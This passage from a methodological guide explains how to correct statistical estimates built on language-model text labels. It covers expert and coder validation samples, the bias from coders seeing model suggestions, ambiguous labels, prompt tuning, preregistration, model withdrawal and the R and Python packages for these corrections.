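Suppose the model flags a comment on platform B that both coders would call hostile, and that g is 0.69 and h is 0.85. The coders read one comment in ten, and the expert rules on a quarter of those.

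| Who read the comment | Improved coder label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.69 |
| Coders only | 0.85 | 2.29 |
| Coders and expert, who rules it hostile | 1.45 | 8.29 |
| Coders and expert, who rules it civil | −2.55 | −31.71 |

If the expert would call the comment civil, its improved coder label is 0.85 three times out of four and −2.55 otherwise, which averages to 0. The method therefore removes the coders' bias even if they all share it, without assuming anything about how they make mistakes.

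Every item the coders read must have some chance of reaching the expert. Many teams send the expert only disagreements, so they never learn how often two coders agree on the wrong answer. Teams can still send disagreements more often. In some of Chew and Williams's simulations, an item the coders agreed on was one-eleventh as likely to reach the expert as one they disagreed on.

In a simulation of 50,000 items, two coders read about 5,000. Ordinary DSL failed when it treated the coders' majority vote as the truth. Its coefficients were at least 0.4 below the true value of 1, and its 95% intervals never contained that value. The estimated share of positive items was nearly right on average, so a researcher who checked only the share might have missed the problem.

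A researcher could also run DSL on the expert's rulings and ignore the coders. This gave valid intervals, but the two-step method gave a more precise estimate in two of the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Expert rulings | Fall in typical error from adding the coders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful coders | About 1,250 | 17% |
| Average model and coders | About 1,250 | 10% |
| Weak model, noisy coders | About 500 | 1% |

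In the first scenario, 10,000 coder labels give the same gain as about 575 extra expert rulings. If the team collected the coder labels only for this purpose, a ruling would have to cost at least 17 times as much as a coder's label for that to be worthwhile. The method makes more sense when a project already has the coders' labels.

Chew and Williams also tested the method on about 116,000 Wikipedia discussion comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks. They treated the labels from a separate panel of crowd workers as the truth. The typical error fell by about 15%, from 0.098 to 0.083. The machine labels came from a simple classifier based on word frequencies, so human coders may add less when a strong language model does the labelling.

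In the simulations, treating h's predicted rulings as if the expert had made them gave estimates with little bias. But the intervals were far too narrow, with coverage of 65%, 26% and 7% in the three scenarios.

The two-step method still depends on the expert's rulings being correct. When Chew and Williams made the rulings wrong for 5% of items on average, with more errors where the main explanatory variable was high, coverage fell from 94% to 78%.

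### When coders see the model's answer first

Some teams show coders the model's label and ask them to correct it, because checking a label seems easier than labelling a text from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice in a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators. The main texts were 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt with whichever of 20 themes applied, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4.

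| | Annotators worked alone | Annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average F1 score, judged by the annotators' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Suggested themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover different ways of showing the suggestions, including one that told people the suggestions came from an AI. The last row shows how the suggestions could change a study's findings. With suggestions, "basing decisions on data" went from the least common of three personal motives for vaccination to a tie for second place.

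When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1-70B, Llama's F1 score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed with each other less than that, with an F1 score of 0.62, so people seem to have moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw. The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed, but the models can't both be right where they differ. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. The annotators were crowd workers doing a subjective task, and experts might be less influenced by suggestions.

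This effect undermines a correction because the coders miss some of the model's errors. In a typical sample of 500 comments from platform B, the model makes 10 misses and 40 false positives. If the coders see its labels and accept 60% of its mistakes, they will find only 4 misses and 16 false positives.

| | Coders don't see the model's labels | Coders see them |
|---|---|---|
| Model's measured accuracy | 90% | 96% |
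| Correction | −6.0 points | −2.4 points |
| Basic PPI estimate (true share: 20%) | 20.0% | 23.6% |
| Standard error | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |

The estimate is worse, but it looks more precise. If all the coders saw the same suggestions, adding more coders wouldn't help, and their agreement would no longer be good evidence that they were right.

Coders should therefore label the validation sample blind, without seeing the model's output, as Törnberg and Chueri's coders did. Coders are no longer blind if they saw that output in an earlier task. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated video ads, lists which of its human labels were blind. In one comparison, the screen didn't show the model's findings, but one of the two reviewers had already seen them in an earlier round.

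### When there is no true label

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. Any two of them agreed on whether a text used emotive rhetoric only 53% of the time on average, little better than tossing coins. It is hard to say what a correct label would be here.

Ludwig and colleagues see little gain in defining the concept as a model's output. They point out that a researcher who did so would need a new concept for every new model. They also ask whether she really can't imagine a procedure she would trust, or just doesn't want to pay for one. If the concept is truly unclear, they suggest comparing the model's labels with experts' labels to find out where they differ and what the concept should mean.

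Nakamura and colleagues question whether human labels should be preferred to a model's. When a model and a coder disagree, the model may be wrong, the coder may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. A correction that treats the coder as right builds one person's reading of every ambiguous text into the result. If models agree with people as well as people agree with each other, and the same texts are hard for both, a researcher needs some other reason to prefer the human label.

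Their evidence comes from 100 texts per study, which 13 models and the three researchers labelled. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second row leaves out the oldest model, which did worse than the others.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
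| Agreement between models and people (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement rate with one person when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement rate with one person when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The models also disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided people. This is good evidence that some texts are hard for everyone. It is weaker evidence that models can replace trained coders, because the researchers did not train or practise coding together. They note that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also wrote the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested.

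Model labels can still bias a regression even when the model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The model's disagreements with people could be concentrated on one platform, while people's disagreements with each other are spread at random.

Sometimes a text seems to have no true label only because the codebook is incomplete. For one study, on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. This was only one task, but it supports Ludwig and colleagues' suspicion that researchers may give up on a true label too early.

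Researchers at Caltech found that improved prompts fixed only 34.8% of models' initial mistakes, and that confident mistakes were the hardest to fix. The models may have been using their own version of the concept they were labelling. But any answer that differed from the reference label counted as a mistake, so some of the mistakes that remained may be cases where the label itself is questionable.

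If some texts stay ambiguous under a good codebook, the researcher can report a range. Nakamura and colleagues' method counts every ambiguous text first as negative and then as positive:

lowest share = share of texts that are clearly positive

highest share = lowest share + share of texts that are ambiguous

If 17% of platform B's comments are clearly hostile and 10% are ambiguous, the hostile share is between 17% and 27%. If platform A's range is 18% to 22%, the gap between B and A could be anywhere from −5 to +9 points. More data won't narrow this range, because its width comes from the ambiguous comments. To avoid reading every comment, the researcher uses disagreement between models to predict which ones are ambiguous, then corrects the predictions with a random sample that she judges herself. The basic version of this method assumes that the labels on clear comments are right, so it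 doesn't remove ordinary labelling errors.

When readers disagree, she can also get a single answer by asking what share of them would call a comment a personal attack, rather than whether it is one. If 60% would, a randomly chosen reader's label (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise) is 0.6 on average, which is the correct share.

The choice of target made a large difference in Chew and Williams's Wikipedia data. They used one crowd worker's label per comment to estimate how personal attacks related to whether the writer was logged in. When the target was based on the panel's majority verdict, the coefficient was off by 0.41 and none of the 95% intervals contained the target. When it was based on the share of the panel that saw an attack, the coefficient was off by only 0.01 and 98% of the intervals contained the target. A single reader's label can stand in for the share when the label is the outcome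 and the readers are a random sample of the people whose judgment matters. When the label is an explanatory variable, the estimated effect shrinks because one reader's label is a noisy measure of the share.

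## What should a study do and report?

Most published studies check their model's labels in some way, but few report enough for a reader to judge how good the check was. Desai and colleagues found 50 measurement tasks in leading social science journals. In 39 of them, researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept. They used human annotations or survey answers in 30 tasks and the output of another program in 16, with some tasks using both. In eight tasks, the other program was an off-the-shelf tool, such as a word-counting dictionary, and for six of these, the researchers had not tested the tool on their own texts. Agreement with a tool of unknown accuracy is weak evidence that the model is right.

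The human checks were sometimes limited too. In one study, people labelled 50 of 68,000 posts. With 50 labels, an estimated accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Another team had a model label headlines for four concepts and validated only the labels for the most important concept.

| What the researchers reported | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Model | 48 |
| Prompt | 45 |
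| Settings such as temperature | 26 |
| What they did with refusals and unusable answers | 21 |
| How they turned the model's answer into a label | 6 |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because researchers often named only a product, such as "ChatGPT", and not the version.

Refusals can bias a result even after a correction. One team that Desai and colleagues describe discarded texts that triggered a content filter. Suppose 1,000 of platform B's 5,000 comments are hostile, and a filter blocks a quarter of the hostile comments and none of the civil ones. If the researcher drops the 250 blocked comments, 15.8% of the rest are hostile. Correcting her estimate with a validation sample from the rest would give 15.8%, not the true 20%. She should keep the blocked comments in the collection, give them all the same placeholder label, and let coders check them like any others.

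Desai and colleagues did not report how many studies corrected their estimates for labelling errors. In the older review by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, one study in 48 made such a correction.

### A procedure

1. **Define the target quantity and write the codebook.** The researcher states which number she wants, for which collection, and whose judgment counts as correct.
2. **Develop the prompt on a separate set of human-labelled items.** She can read the model's mistakes on these items and revise the prompt as often as she likes.
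3. **Fix the labelling configuration.** This includes the exact model version, the settings, and the rules for refusals and for turning answers into labels. She then labels the whole collection in one run.
4. **Draw the validation sample by known probabilities.** It must not include development items. If the target covers the whole collection, she can count the development items by their human labels and estimate the rest.
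5. **Have people label the sample blind,** because coders who see the model's answer tend to accept its mistakes.
6. **Choose the correction** before seeing its result. The choice depends mainly on whether the model label is the outcome or an explanatory variable.
7. **Report the uncorrected, human-only and corrected estimates together,** with the number of human labels and how she chose the items.

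*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) recommends developing the codebook through repeated rounds of labelling. Research assistants label a sample independently, discuss their disagreements and label it again until they agree well enough. They then move to new texts, and stop when they reach that level of agreement on the first attempt. In six tasks from management research, codebooks written this way raised Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and human experts by 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The comparison somewhat favours the new codebooks, because the experts had used them to produce the reference labels.

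A study with a better codebook still needs a correction. In a simulation by Cheng and colleagues, better codebooks and reference labels raised the accuracy of the chosen configuration from 85% to 96%. Coverage of the uncorrected 95% intervals rose from 32% to 90%, so even at 96% accuracy the intervals missed the true effect twice as often as they should.

Some common advice about human labels suits step 2 better than step 4. Fang and colleagues suggest balancing the labelled items across categories, which helps a researcher see how the model handles rare ones. But prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives the wrong share when the validation sample is balanced by true category, as shown earlier. Fang and colleagues also mention having a strong model draft the reference labels for people to verify, but coders who see those drafts are no longer blind.

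### Tuning the prompt on the validation sample

Tuning the prompt on the validation sample makes the model's errors unusually rare there, so the correction can come out too small.

In a typical sample of 500 comments from platform B, the model wrongly flags 40 civil comments. Suppose the researcher reads these 40 and adds rules to the prompt for the slang they contain. The new rules fix 30 of them. Comments outside the sample contain other slang, so the rules fix only a quarter of the false positives there, and the model now flags 24% of those comments. The table compares a correction based on the sample she used to tune the prompt with one based on 500 new comments.

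| | Sample used for tuning | New random sample |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10 | 30 |
| Misses | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| Average correction | 0 points | −4 points |
| Basic PPI estimate (true share: 20%) | 24% | 20% |
| Standard error | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

With the first sample, her 95% interval runs from about 21.8% to 26.2% and does not contain the true share. The prompt is better than the old one, but she can no longer measure how much better.

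Choosing from a fixed list of prompts causes a milder bias, which Fang and colleagues call the winner's curse. If ten prompts all have platform B's error rates and she picks the one that scores best on 500 comments, part of its lead is luck. The corrected share from that prompt would be about 1.2 points too high on average if the prompts' errors were unrelated. Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, so the real bias would be smaller.

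The simplest remedy is to split the human labels. Fang and colleagues propose using 10–20% of them to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose between the finished prompts, and 20–30% to measure the chosen prompt's performance. That split suits a study whose main aim is to report accuracy, but with 600 human labels it leaves at most 180 for a correction. A researcher who needs a precise estimate would do better to compare fewer prompts, perhaps on 100 labels, and keep the other 500 for the correction.

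Cross-fitting lets a researcher use every label both to fit the prediction rules and to correct the estimate. In *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that it keeps the corrected estimate exactly unbiased, whatever algorithm produces the predictions, provided each prediction rule is tested only on labels it was not fitted to. They applied the method to a trial that paid 1,000 adults $1,000 a month for three years, using a language model to predict the participants' outcomes. When they used only 10% of the real outcomes, the fitted predictions cut the variance by 15% to 46% compared with using those outcomes alone. Coverage of the 95% intervals averaged 94.7%.

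The proof covers fitted prediction rules, but the same logic should apply to a program that picks prompts. The program would choose a prompt using four-fifths of the human labels, and the researcher would apply that prompt to the other fifth and to all the comments without human labels. She would do this five times, holding out a different fifth each time, and average the results, so the language model would label the collection up to five times. Cross-fitting doesn't help if she revised the prompt by hand after reading all the comments, because what she learned from each fifth would affect every prompt.

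Reusing labels can reduce error substantially. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) tested this with models trained further on human labels. At the larger of its label budgets, cross-fitting cut the typical error by 20% to 24% compared with a single split.

### Three estimates side by side

The next table shows an example report for platform B. By chance, 110 of the 500 comments in this validation sample are hostile, more than the expected 100.

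| Method | Hostile share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 5,000 comments | 26.2% | 24.9% to 27.4% |
| Human-only, 500 comments | 22.0% | 18.4% to 25.6% |
| Tuned PPI | 21.0% | 18.4% to 23.6% |

The gap between the first and third rows is an estimate of the model's bias, about five points. The model's labels added precision to the extent that the third interval is narrower than the second.

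The last two rows also provide a check on the sampling. For tuned PPI, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about

√(human-only standard error² − corrected standard error²)

Here that is 1.3 points, and the estimates differ by 1.0. A difference of four points would suggest that the validation sample doesn't resemble the rest of the collection, perhaps because coders skipped some comments. A small difference is weaker evidence that it does, since the check detects only differences that show up in the model's labels.

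Researchers who compare groups should also report the error rates and the number of human labels for each group, because overall accuracy can hide error rates that differ between groups.

### What preregistration adds after a correction

A correction removes the bias of any configuration that the researcher fixed in advance, but she can still get a false result by chance if she tries many configurations and chooses among the results. Suppose platforms A and B are equally hostile, and she tries 20 configurations that all have platform B's error rates. She corrects each one with the same human labels and reports the most significant gap. If the configurations' errors are unrelated, she will find a false difference more than 40% of the time instead of 5%. If their errors overlap, the figure will be lower but still above 5%.

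Preregistration can prevent this if the researcher registers the plan before the coders start labelling. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, ordinary preregistration protects a study because the data don't exist yet, but a researcher can secretly run a released model as often as she likes before registering. Human labels don't exist until people produce them, so a study with a new validation sample regains much of that protection. The plan should name the target, the configuration, the sampling probabilities, the correction and the rules for excluding items.

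For studies without human labels, the paper proposes registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The team tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and the other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (half the time). In 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets, a configuration that produced a false result with one model did not produce one with the next.

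The diet figure is weak evidence. A result counted as false if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, which a model guessing at random would do about 31% of the time. Around 69% of purely accidental results would therefore disappear with the next model anyway. A prompt that someone tuned to an old model can fail on a new one, but the new model may share the old one's biases, which only human labels can reveal.

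Reporting every configuration also helps reveal mistakes in the procedure. Uncorrected estimates may vary widely. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, small changes such as rewording a prompt or switching models shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. But corrected estimates should roughly agree. With platform B's error rates and the same 500 human labels, two tuned estimates should seldom differ by more than about 2.5 points. A larger gap points to a mistake, such as tuning a prompt on the validation sample. If a researcher has no reason to prefer one configuration, she can combine them with weights learned from the human labels, as AI-PI does.

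### When the model changes or disappears

A company can withdraw a model while a paper that used it is still under review. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chat interface in 2025, brought it back, and removed it again in 2026. After a withdrawal, other researchers may want to reproduce the analysis from the same labels, or relabel the texts to see whether the finding holds.

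Reproducing the analysis requires the stored outputs. Fang and colleagues recommend logging each request with its full prompt, the model's name, the settings, the date and the answer, then archiving the logs with the code. Researchers may have to remove personal or copyrighted text first. GUIDE-LLM, a 2026 reporting checklist for behavioural science, covers similar details. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) summarizes the checklist as including the model's identity, how the researchers accessed it, any customization, and whether it carried over earlier conversations. That study's own checklist entry lists model names and access dates but warns that the names may later refer to different models.

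An unannounced change to the model during the labelling run is more dangerous, because a correction measured on one version doesn't apply to the other. To reduce this risk, the researcher can label the items in random order and take the validation sample's model labels from the main run. She can also label a few hundred items again at the end. Many such changes will show up as a jump in disagreement between the first and second labels.

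Labelling the data again is easier with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) recommends starting with small, open models for this reason. Small models make more errors, but if a study corrects for them, using a weaker model mainly makes the estimates less precise. A researcher may reasonably accept that in order to use a model that will remain available.

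Cheng and colleagues propose choosing an open-weight backup while the original model is still available. Both models label the same texts, which humans have also labelled, and a regression tests whether one model is right more often. In the five main tasks where a closed model did best, at least one open model was not statistically distinguishable from it.

This doesn't show that the backups are equally good. If only one of two models is right on 40 of 200 texts, the test could miss an accuracy gap of up to about six points. When the task was to sort customer-service messages by intent, the best closed model reached a kappa of 0.43 and no open model exceeded 0.25, yet the test detected no difference for at least one open model. The test compares the share of texts labelled correctly, which can rank models differently from kappa. Two equally accurate models can also make different errors and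 so give different regression coefficients.

A validation sample offers better protection, because the human labels outlast the model. Another researcher can label the collection with any new model, calculate a new correction from the old human labels, and estimate the same target quantity. The new estimate should match the published one within sampling error.

This works only if the new model hasn't learned the validation labels. If the original researcher posts them online, a later model may train on them and make unusually few errors on those items, which biases the correction just as tuning the prompt on them would. She could instead deposit the labels in an archive that requires registration. A replicator who suspects leakage can have people label a few hundred new items.

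### Software

The first four rows below are based on a comparison by Fang and colleagues. The packages are still changing, so a researcher should check a row against the current version before relying on it.

| Package | What it estimates | Role of the model label | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dsl (R) | Linear and logistic regressions and other estimates defined by averages | Outcome or explanatory variable | Human labels with known sampling probabilities |
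| ppi_py (Python) | Almost any standard estimate | Outcome | Human labels for a random sample |
| pspa (R) | Means, quantiles, linear and logistic regressions | Outcome or explanatory variable | Human labels for a random sample |
| ipd (R) | The same as pspa, through a common interface to several methods | Outcome | Human labels for a random sample |
| ValidMLInference (Python, with an R version) | Linear regressions | Explanatory variable | An outside estimate of the false-positive rate, or assumptions about the outcome's distribution |
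| pppower (R, with online calculators) | The number of human labels needed for means, group comparisons, odds ratios and regressions | Outcome | The expected effect, the size of the collection and the model's accuracy |

*ValidMLInference* is the only one of these packages designed for studies with no human labels of their own. Its R function *ols_bca* corrects the coefficient of a yes-or-no label and widens the standard error to reflect uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Battaglia and colleagues define this rate as the share of all items that are false positives, which is 8% on platform B. Entering one minus specificity instead, which is 10%, would overcorrect the coefficient.

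In Chen and colleagues' pppower, the user can describe the model's accuracy by its sensitivity and specificity, a confusion matrix, or the share of variation it explains. The pilot labels that regressions require can come from the development set if the researcher drew it at random. However, the prompt will look better on those items than it is, so she should plan for a somewhat larger validation sample than pppower calculates.
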